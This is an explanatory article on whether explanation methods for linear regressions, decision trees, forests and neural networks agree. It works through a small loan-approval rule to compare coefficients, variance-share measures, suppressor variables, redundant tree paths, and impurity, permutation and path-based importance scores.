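# Do explanation methods for different kinds of machine-learning model agree?

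## Three kinds of model and what it means for their explanations to agree

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes a list of input variables, called features, and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. An explanation method is a way to find out why a model returned a particular output, or which features it relies on in general. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretable machine learning, have proposed dozens of these methods, many of which apply to only one kind of model. People usually explain a linear regression by its coefficients, a decision tree by its rules and a neural network by gradients or relevance scores.

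Whether such explanations agree matters outside research. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. If two defensible methods give different factors, the lender has to choose one method, and the applicant sees only the factors it gives.

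### The models

A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Training picks the weights w and the intercept b that minimize the sum of squared errors on the data. One extra unit of x₁ changes the output by w₁, whatever the values of the other features. Logistic regression, the variant for yes-or-no outcomes, passes the weighted sum of the features plus b through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.

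A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The test at the top, the root, compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right to another test, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the output. With two features one can draw this: the possible inputs fill a rectangle, the tree cuts it into smaller rectangles with horizontal and vertical lines, and the output is constant on each piece. As a formula,

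g(x) = c₁·1[x ∈ R₁] + … + c_ℓ·1[x ∈ R_ℓ]

where R₁ to R_ℓ are the pieces, c₁ to c_ℓ are the leaf values, and each bracket equals 1 if x lies in that piece and 0 otherwise. The output never slopes. It stays flat and then jumps.

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, f = g₁ + … + g_t. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random resample of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting trains the trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones; XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular libraries for it. An ensemble's output is still constant within small boxes of the input space, but a few hundred trees create far too many boxes for anyone to read.

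A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives

h⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = x

with a plain weighted sum at the end. For any given input some of the units, or neurons, sit at zero and the rest are positive. As long as that on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network collapses into a single linear formula, so its graph looks like a sheet folded into flat facets. The weights are all there to inspect, but a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, notes.

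None of these model classes (families of models with the same form) is clearly the most accurate on tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a foundation model (a large network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables) across 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. It ran every model at its default or standard settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking on a given dataset. Still, an analyst with a table of loan applications can often choose freely among the classes, and that choice usually decides which kind of explanation they use.

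### Function, make-up and data

The *function* of a model is the output it gives for each possible input, including inputs that never occur. Its *make-up* is the specific weights, or the specific tests in their order, that compute the function. The *data* are the examples it learned from, with their correlations and gaps.

A model's function is easy to confuse with its make-up, because the names of the model classes describe make-up. Filom and colleagues illustrate the difference with a square in which both features run from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 on the bottom half, 1 on the top left quarter and 2 on the top right quarter. A tree that splits on the vertical feature first needs three leaves. A tree that splits on the horizontal feature first needs four, because it cuts the bottom half in two even though the output is the same on both sides. Both trees return the same output everywhere.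 Given the proportions of data assumed in the example, the two first splits also score almost the same on the criteria that training algorithms use, so training could produce either tree about as easily.

Models of different classes can also compute the same function. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that a three-layer neural network can exactly reproduce any decision tree, with one neuron per test in the first layer and the outputs in the last. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree with identical outputs, provided the tree may test weighted sums of features and keep a linear formula at each leaf. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that trees that test weighted sums are fully equivalent to a class of networks whose output is piecewise constant.

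Villani and McBurney's theorems show that a tree and a network can compute the same function. They take this to mean that a network can be understood as an interpretable model, which seems too generous for any sizeable network. Each neuron can be on or off, so fifty neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a quadrillion. Even if most of those never occur, the equivalent tree is no easier to read than the network's weights, and Villani and McBurney call finding and storing all the pieces a challenge.

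### The forms an explanation takes

A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant, and a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A *built-in* explanation comes directly from the model's own parts, such as a coefficient or the path through a tree. A *post hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. There is no sharp line between built-in and post hoc explanations. *Methods Overview* gives the example of logistic regression, whose coefficients most people have to convert into odds ratios before they can interpret them.

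Explanations also come in three forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the output. Most research on agreement concerns attributions because two lists of numbers are easy to compare.

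### Three comparisons

When several explanation methods are applied to one model, the function, the make-up and the data stay fixed, and only the method changes. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found frequent disagreement. One possible cause is sampling error, because many methods estimate their scores by random sampling and give noisy answers when the sample is small. Krishna and colleagues guarded against this by sampling until the scores settled, or by using far more samples than recommended, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

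The other cause is that the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this disagreement without error. Each method chooses a reference point to compare the input with, or a way to handle unknown features, and different choices give different answers that are equally correct on their own terms. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that the methods disagree because the task is underdetermined, since nobody has settled what a good explanation is. On either account, two conflicting attributions for one prediction do not show that one of them is wrong.

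*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. That is reasonable when the methods rest on different assumptions, but methods that share an assumption can agree on a wrong explanation if that assumption is false.

Implementation invariance is the requirement that a method give the same explanation for any two models that return the same output for every possible input. Some popular methods violate it. On the two trees in the square, the original version of TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for scoring the features of tree models, ranks a different feature first in each tree on at least 27% of the data points. A scoring rule that depends only on the function gives both trees the same scores. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two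 trees with identical predictions where this version of TreeSHAP scores the same feature positive in one tree and negative in the other.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. Only the function affects the applicant, so for the applicant a score that flips with the order of the tests is an artefact. An engineer who wants to know how the program arrives at its output might reasonably want a different explanation for each program.

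**Different models trained on the same data.** These models may compute different functions, even if they are about equally accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate high-risk. Prior convictions get the largest share of the attribution in the boosted trees (38%), while age gets the largest share in the logistic regression (42%). Each explanation can be entirely accurate about its own model, so the disagreement is a problem only if someone reads one of them as a fact about the defendant or about crime.

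Thackshanaramana calls two models "prediction-equivalent" when they assign the same label to every row of the dataset. This is a much weaker condition than computing the same function. The models can assign different labels to any input outside the dataset, and even on a row inside it, one may give a probability of 0.51 where the other gives 0.99. A difference between their explanations may therefore reflect a difference between the models.

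Everyday comparisons often change both the model and the explanation method. Someone who compares a regression's coefficients with a tree's rules, for example, cannot tell whether the model or the method caused a mismatch. Careful studies vary one at a time. Krishna and colleagues apply different methods to the same model, while Thackshanaramana applies the same method to different models.

### Measuring agreement

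When Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement, 21 said they rely on the set of top features, 19 on the direction of each feature's effect and 18 on the order of the top features. Almost none compared the raw scores, and 24 thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since one method may return the weights of a small linear model and another shares of a probability. The usual measures of agreement therefore use only the order or sign of the scores.

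Take two invented attributions for one loan decision. The ranks go by size and ignore the sign.

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | 1 | +0.20 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Savings | +0.15 | 3 | −0.05 | 4 |
| Years in job | +0.05 | 4 | +0.10 | 3 |

*Spearman rank correlation* compares the two orders as a whole. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed order). Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is a feature's difference in rank and n is the number of features. Every feature here moves by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

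*Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-scoring features that A and B have in common. For k = 1 it is 0, because A puts income first and B puts debt first. For k = 2 it is 1, and for k = 3 it is 2/3.

*Sign agreement* is the share of features that push the output the same way in both attributions. Only savings differs in sign, so sign agreement over all four features is 3/4. Krishna and colleagues use a stricter version that counts a feature only if it is in both top-k lists and has the same sign in both. One of their interviewees had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and considered that a clear disagreement.

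The same pair of attributions can therefore score 0, 0.6, 0.75 or 1, depending on the measure, so a reported rate of agreement means little unless the measure is stated. Thackshanaramana prefers Spearman's correlation because practitioners and regulators work with rankings, and counts anything below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. The two attributions in the table have a correlation of 0.6, which is above that threshold, yet a lender who may name only one main factor would name income under A and debt under B. Ranking the signed scores from most positive to most negative, instead of by size, raises the correlation to 0.8.

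Using few features also inflates agreement scores. With four features, two random rankings have a correlation of 0.6 or higher about one time in five. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compare the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6 however much the methods differ.

### A loan rule

The following example is small enough to work through each family of methods by hand. A lender approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a steady income (x₁ = 1) *and* low debt (x₂ = 1). Otherwise the output is 0. Income is steady for 90% of applicants and debt is low for 50%, independently of each other.

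| Income steady (x₁) | Debt low (x₂) | Share of applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 |

The mean output is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Rules of this form are a common test case. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) uses a small tree that computes an AND, and Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂. Neither feature is enough for an approval on its own, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

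Models can also compute the rule in different ways. A tree can test income and debt in either order. A network with a single ReLU neuron can compute it as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). A linear regression cannot reproduce it, because an output of 0 in the bottom three rows of the table forces the intercept and both weights to be 0, which makes the output in the top row 0 too.

The tree, the neuron and the product x₁x₂ give the same output for all four kinds of applicant, but their outputs differ in between. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.6, the product is 0.36, the neuron gives 0.2, and a tree with both thresholds at 0.5 gives 1. No actual applicant has these values, so the lender would never notice the difference. But some explanation methods evaluate a model at such in-between points, and for those methods these are three different functions.

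## Linear regression: what the coefficients do and do not explain

A linear regression cannot reproduce the loan rule exactly, but it can come close. Least squares, applied to the four kinds of applicant in their stated proportions, gives

f(x) = −0.45 + 0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂

The model outputs 0.95 for an applicant with a steady income and low debt, 0.45 for low debt alone, 0.05 for a steady income alone and −0.45 for neither. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the model makes the same decisions as the rule.

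Statisticians have several standard ways to measure how much each feature matters in a linear model. For the loan data, debt can be about two to nine times as important as income, depending on the measure. Linear models are still often considered self-explanatory, and some methods explain a complicated model by fitting a small linear one to it.

### Coefficients and contributions

The raw coefficients are the weights, 0.5 for income and 0.9 for debt. Each equals the share of applicants for whom that feature makes a difference under the rule. A steady income makes a difference only to applicants with low debt, who are 50% of the total, and low debt makes a difference only to applicants with a steady income, who are 90%. If these proportions were swapped, least squares would swap the coefficients too, although the rule would be the same.

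Raw coefficients also depend on units. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015), a review of ways to rank features, gives the example of height, whose coefficient grows a hundredfold when the unit changes from centimetres to metres. The predictions do not change. The usual remedy is the standardised coefficient, w_j × s_j / s_y, where s_j is the standard deviation of the feature and s_y that of the target. For the loan data, this gives 0.30 for income and 0.90 for debt.

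Standardising a coefficient removes its units but makes it depend on the spread of the data. If nearly every applicant had a steady income, its standardised coefficient would be close to zero, however much a steady income mattered to the few who lacked one. The political scientist Christopher Achen preferred raw coefficients where the features have a natural scale. Grömping also objects to standardised coefficients, because dividing by the spread adds something artificial.

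Both kinds of coefficient are global. For a single applicant, the natural measure is each feature's local contribution, w_j(x_j − mean of x_j), which compares the applicant with the average applicant. For an approved applicant, income contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 and debt contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. Adding these contributions to the mean output of 0.45 gives the prediction of 0.95.

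Debt now counts nine times as much as income, because most applicants have a steady income and having one barely distinguishes this applicant from the others. For an applicant with low debt and no steady income, the contributions are +0.45 for debt and −0.45 for income. Someone who saw only the 0.05 could easily conclude that income matters little, although the rule never approves anyone without a steady income.

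### Shares of explained variance

Another approach divides R², the share of the target's variance that the model accounts for, among the inputs. The loan model has an R² of 0.91. Because income and debt are independent, each one's contribution is the square of its standardised coefficient, which is 0.09 for income and 0.82 for debt.

With correlated features there is no such clean split. For two features with variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ, the explained variance is

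w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + 2w₁w₂√(v₁v₂)ρ

and the last term belongs to both features at once. The best-known way to divide it is LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. It adds the features to the regression one at a time, records how much R² rises at each step, repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's gains.

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income and savings, with all three variables scaled to a variance of 1. The weights are 0.6 for income and 0.2 for savings, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Together they explain 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.52 of the variance in repayment.

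- If income enters first, it explains (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5)² = 0.49, and savings add the remaining 0.03.
- If savings enter first, they explain (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5)² = 0.25, and income adds 0.27.

The LMG share of income is therefore (0.49 + 0.27)/2 = 0.38, and that of savings is (0.03 + 0.25)/2 = 0.14. Other measures give different numbers for the same regression:

| Measure | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
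| R² of the feature on its own | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Gain in R² when the feature enters last | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Standardised coefficient × correlation with target | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| LMG | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| PMVD | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

If income and savings were uncorrelated, every row would show 0.36 and 0.04. The two values in a row always add up to R² only in the last three rows. Many statisticians reject the product in the fourth row because it can be negative.

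PMVD, in the last row, also averages over orders, but it gives more weight to orders in which the strong features come first. Its inventor, Barry Feldman, wanted a feature with a coefficient of zero to receive a share of zero, which LMG does not guarantee. If the coefficient of savings were 0 instead of 0.2, LMG would still give savings a share of 0.045, because savings would explain some of the variance when entered before income.

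Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, defends giving a nonzero score to a feature whose coefficient is zero, though this looks like a flaw. The coefficient can be zero because the feature affects the target only through other features in the model, as education might affect repayment only through income and savings. Someone deciding where to intervene would not want education to score zero. The coefficient can also be zero because the feature is only a by-product of another feature, in which case zero is the sensible score. The same regression fits both causal explanations, so the data cannot show which score is right. In the 2015 review, Grömping concludes that none of these measures has a convincing theoretical basis, though some are useful for a crude assessment.

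### Suppressor variables

Correlation causes a worse problem than an ambiguous split. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels of a brain recording. One picks up the signal of interest together with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

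In this example, the target is a signal, x₁ is that signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the target perfectly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, yet x₂ on its own contains no information about the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

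A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative variable. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first channel differs between two classes. Its correlation with the class is 0.83, and the second channel's is 0.04. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

Variance shares do not solve the problem. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, x₁ explains half the variance of the target on its own, x₂ explains none, and together they explain all of it. LMG gives x₁ a share of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and x₂ a share of (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. As the noise in x₁ grows, the share of x₂ approaches one half.

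Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast, which also raises glucose. The best model subtracts the effect of the meal. In their simulated data, it is a logistic regression with weights of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrates eaten. The negative weight is correct because a given glucose reading is less alarming after a large breakfast. Someone who took it as a finding about diabetes would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

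### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace the confusion to the difference between backward and forward models. A backward model, such as a regression or classifier, computes the target from the features. A forward model describes how the target signal appears in each feature. The weights of a backward model act as a filter that both amplifies the signal and cancels the noise, and nobody can tell from a weight alone which of these it does.

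They prove that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model, provided that whatever the forward model leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the output. Its parameters, the activation pattern, are for a model with one output

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

In the example with weights (1, −1), the output f(x) is the signal. The signal varies with x₁ and is unrelated to x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon trying to find which brain region carries a function needs the pattern, while an engineer building a device to decode brain activity needs the weights.

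For least squares, the covariance of a feature with the model's output equals its covariance with the target. The pattern therefore contains the same information as comparing each feature with the target separately, without any model. For the loan data, the covariance is 0.045 for income and 0.225 for debt, five times as large. In the noise example, again with equal variances, dropping x₂ from the regression lowers the weight of x₁ from 1 to 0.5 and makes the predictions much worse, but the covariance of x₁ with the target stays the same. The pattern describes the data well but explains little about how this particular model computes its output.

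### How other explanation methods treat suppressors

Many methods designed for complicated models have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) took a version of the two-feature example with correlated Gaussian noise and derived the score each method gives the suppressor when explaining the best possible classifier. The score is non-zero for gradients, which for a linear model are the weights; for LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input; and for SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. One version of SHAP gives exactly the local contributions described above.

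Permutation importance measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are shuffled. It fails because the suppressor does matter for accuracy, so a test based on accuracy will always detect it. When the suppressor's values are shuffled, the model subtracts another example's noise from x₁, so the noise no longer cancels and the error rises.

The activation pattern and a measure based on how the average output varies with the feature both give the suppressor a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the use of correlations in the training data, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gives the suppressor a non-zero score.

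For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the same group (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers and scored each method on how well it ranked the pixels related to the class above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and the activation pattern came close to 1.

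The experiment shows that the problem is large and that a better classifier does not fix it. It is less informative as a comparison of methods, because the researchers defined a correct explanation as one that highlights pixels associated with the class, and the activation pattern estimates that association.

Activation patterns apply only to linear models and give one global answer. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend them to single predictions of any model with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes how each feature varies with the output of the small linear model:

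a_j = Cov(x_j, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

Here w holds the weights of the small model, and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate when there are few nearby examples. The method uses the small model's output instead of the true label because the aim is to explain the model.

On a test problem with two informative features and one suppressor, LIME and gradients gave the suppressor substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The accompanying derivation assumes that features are as strongly correlated near the input as in the whole dataset. This is reasonable for a wide neighbourhood, but in a very narrow one the correlations weaken and the pattern moves closer to the ordinary weights.

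Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images of simple shapes hidden in noise, where it usually beat the other explanation methods. When the shapes moved and rotated in correlated noise, it did no better than two edge-detection filters and sometimes did worse. Those filters don't use the model, so a high score on this test does not prove that a method has explained the model. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each input, which a lender may be unable to share.

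### Is a suppressor important?

Researchers disagree about whether a non-zero score for a suppressor is an error. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is. They propose the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, look for new scientific relationships and choose interventions, and that a non-zero score for a suppressor misleads them in all three. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and a doctor who sees a high score for age may think that the model is faulty or that age is a risk factor.

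The opposing view is that the weight of −1 correctly describes the model, because raising x₂ by one unit while leaving x₁ alone lowers the output by one. Sensitivity, a widely cited axiom for explanation methods, requires a feature to have a non-zero score whenever changing that feature alone changes the output. Statisticians similarly require that a feature with a non-zero coefficient receive a non-zero share of the variance, a requirement Grömping calls inclusion. No score can satisfy both inclusion and the association property when the model contains a pure suppressor.

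Much of the dispute is about what it means for a model to use a feature. In the brain recording, a stronger heartbeat raises both x₁ and x₂, but the output does not change because the model subtracts x₂. The output is therefore independent of x₂ over the examples that actually occur. A change in x₂ affects the output only if someone edits x₂ in the data file and leaves x₁ as it was.

This matters when the feature is a protected attribute. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a hiring model with a large weight on sex may be using a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. A regulator would want to know which, but can't tell from the weight. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise points out that a high score for a watermark in an image does not prove that the model relies on the watermark as a shortcut to the answer.

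The association property has a weakness of its own, because it considers features one at a time. Let two features each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and let the target be their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so under a strict reading both must score zero, although together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe raise this objection themselves. (They use a product of 0s and 1s, for which it does not quite work, since each factor of such a product is associated with the result.)

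Martin and Haufe propose scoring each feature while setting the others by intervention, as in an experiment, instead of just observing them. In the diabetes example, breakfast then scores zero, and the correction for breakfast counts towards the importance of glucose. The calculation requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They acknowledge that such a graph is usually hard to obtain and often requires expert knowledge.

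When a lender must tell an applicant what lowered a score, the weights and local contributions are the right source, including those for suppressor variables, because the applicant is asking about the model. They are misleading when used to learn what makes borrowers repay.

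## Decision trees and forests: rules, splits and importance scores

A decision tree can reproduce the loan rule exactly. The usual explanation of its decision is the applicant's path from the root to a leaf, which reads as a rule such as "income is steady and debt is low, so approve".

Two trees compute the loan rule. One tests income first and the other tests debt first, and each runs its second test only if the applicant passes the first.

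| Applicant | Path if income comes first | Path if debt comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | steady income, low debt: approve | low debt, steady income: approve |
| Steady income, high debt | steady income, high debt: refuse | high debt: refuse |
| No steady income, low debt | no steady income: refuse | low debt, no steady income: refuse |
| No steady income, high debt | no steady income: refuse | high debt: refuse |

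The trees make the same decision about every applicant, but they list the same conditions only for those who are approved. If an applicant fails both tests, one tree's path shows only the income problem and the other's shows only the debt problem. Both paths are correct, since either problem is enough for a refusal, but an applicant who fixes only the one shown will be refused again.

### Conditions the output does not need

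In the second row of the table, the income-first path lists a steady income among the conditions for a refusal. But the applicant's income made no difference, because the rule refuses everyone with high debt. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls such a condition redundant.

To find redundant conditions, they drop the conditions from the path one at a time, and put each one back only if the input could otherwise reach a leaf with a different output. Once they have tried every condition, the remaining ones are a sufficient reason for the output.

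One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an article. The path for a short article by a known author in a follow-up thread has three conditions, but the thread condition is redundant because the tree predicts that the user will read any short article in a new thread, whoever wrote it. Another example is a tree for tic-tac-toe boards, produced by a program that searches for optimal small trees. One of its paths has five conditions, but two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

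Better training cannot always prevent redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that returns 1 if at least one of m yes-or-no features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a 1 determines the output and a 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer feature. Some path must therefore test all m features, with only the last equal to 1, although that 1 is enough to determine the output. The loan rule is the same problem for m = 2 with yes and no swapped, so both loan trees have a redundant condition.

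They also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six, and ITI, which grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of paths had redundant conditions with Interpretable AI and 46.9% with ITI. The rate varied a lot between datasets. With Interpretable AI, it was 86% on data about cars and zero on data about handwritten digits. In published examples of optimal sparse trees, 55% to 75% of paths had redundant conditions.

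The redundant paths covered on average 20.1% of the possible inputs for the first program and 37.7% for the second. The share of real cases could be quite different. In each loan tree, the redundant path covers one of the four possible inputs, but that input accounts for 45% of applicants in the tree that tests income first and 5% in the tree that tests debt first.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretable means having short explanations. But their results suggest that a lender can keep the tree and shorten its paths, since removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program and 0.29 for the second. Shortening does not help the applicant who fails both tests, though, because that path has only one condition.

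### Impurity importance

A forest has too many paths to read, so analysts usually summarise it with an importance score for each feature. The most common score is based on the measure used to choose splits during training.

Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. If a share p of the group has the outcome "approve", the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided. Trees that predict numbers use variance instead. At each node, the training algorithm tries the available splits and keeps the one that most reduces the average impurity of the resulting groups. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it, with each split weighted by the share of examples that reach it. In a forest, a feature's importance is its average importance across the trees.

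Among all loan applicants p is 0.45, so the impurity is 0.495. A split on debt leaves a high-debt group with an impurity of 0 and a low-debt group with an impurity of 0.18. Each group contains half the applicants, so the average impurity falls to 0.09 and debt scores 0.405. The split on income then removes the remaining impurity, so income scores 0.09. If the tree splits on income first, income scores 0.045 and debt scores 0.45. Debt is therefore 4.5 times as important as income in the first tree and ten times as important in the second.

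A training algorithm that considers every feature would split on debt first, because that reduces impurity more. But in a random forest, the algorithm considers only a random selection of the features at each split, so some trees would start with income.

Impurity importance also favours features that offer many possible splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated datasets of 120 examples with a yes-or-no target and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, all five were unrelated to the target, so a fair measure would score them equally. Over 1,000 runs with a standard random forest, the average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories.

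This happens because the algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and a feature with more possible splits is more likely to have one that looks good by chance. A feature with two categories can divide the data in only one way, one with four in seven ways, and one with 20 in more than half a million. In a second experiment, the two-category feature did affect the target. The probability of a positive outcome was 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. The feature's impurity importance was still only slightly higher than in the noise experiment, and the measure failed to identify it as informative.

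The high score for a noise feature is accurate in one sense, because the trees did split on that feature, but it badly misleads anyone who wants to know what predicts the outcome. Geneticists, for example, often use the scores for that purpose. Strobl and colleagues recommend a type of forest that chooses the feature for each split using a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, and trains each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, instead correct the impurity scores. Their version removes the bias and is almost as fast to compute as the original.

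### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures accuracy and ignores the splits. The random sample on which a tree trains leaves some examples over. One records the tree's accuracy on these left-over examples, shuffles the values of one feature among them, and records the accuracy again. With T trees, the importance of feature x_j is the average drop:

VI(x_j) = (1/T) Σ (accuracy of tree t − accuracy of tree t after shuffling x_j)

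For the loan rule, shuffling income changes the income value of 18% of applicants. The decision changes only for those with low debt, so accuracy drops by 0.09. Shuffling debt changes the debt value of 50% of applicants and changes the decision for the 90% of them with a steady income, so accuracy drops by 0.45. Debt is five times as important as income, whichever feature the tree tests first.

In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the permutation scores of noise features averaged close to zero. But scores varied more between runs for features with more categories, so a noise feature could easily rank first in a single analysis. When the two-category feature had a weak effect (probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55), the standard forest ranked it first in 23% of runs and the recommended forest in 37%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With the strong effect, the rates were 96% and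 99%, respectively.

Permutation importance can also mislead when features are correlated. Shuffling a feature breaks its links with both the target and the other features. Either break can lower accuracy, so a feature can score highly just because it is correlated with others. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) generated data from a linear model with twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Two of those four had coefficients of 5, and two of the independent features had coefficients of −5, so both pairs mattered equally in the model. Permutation importance greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features, including one whose coefficient was 0.

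They instead shuffle a feature only among examples with similar values of the features it correlates with. This made the two pairs almost equal in importance, but still somewhat overstated the importance of correlated features with small or zero coefficients. On a dataset of 310 amino acid sequences with 104 features, the change moved one chemical property from 11th to 7th in the importance ranking.

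Calling a score "overstated" assumes that a feature's importance is what it adds once the others are known. In an example from the same paper, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the link disappears among equally ill patients. Ordinary permutation importance can give complications a high score, while the conditional version should give them a low one. The same choice arises in linear regression, where how much credit a correlated feature gets depends on whether it enters the model first or last.

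### Credit along the path

Neither kind of importance explains an individual decision. Saabas's method explains one by following its path through the tree and recording how the average output changes at each step. According to *tree explainer*, the documentation of a Python tool, Kuz'min and colleagues introduced the idea for regression in 2011, and Palczewska and colleagues extended it to classification in 2013, a year before Saabas wrote about it.

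Every node has a mean output, the average over the training examples that reach it. The feature tested at a node gets the change in this mean as its credit:

credit = mean output at the next node − mean output at this node

The credits and the mean at the root add up to the prediction. In a forest, each feature's credit is its average over the trees. Saabas's post *Why model interpretation?* compares this with linear regression, where each feature has one fixed coefficient. In a tree, a feature's credit also depends on the other features, because they help determine the path.

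For an approved applicant, the mean in the tree that tests income first is 0.45 at the root, 0.50 among applicants with a steady income and 1 at the leaf, so income gets 0.05 and debt gets 0.50. In the tree that tests debt first, the means are 0.45, 0.90 and 1, so debt gets 0.45 and income gets 0.10.

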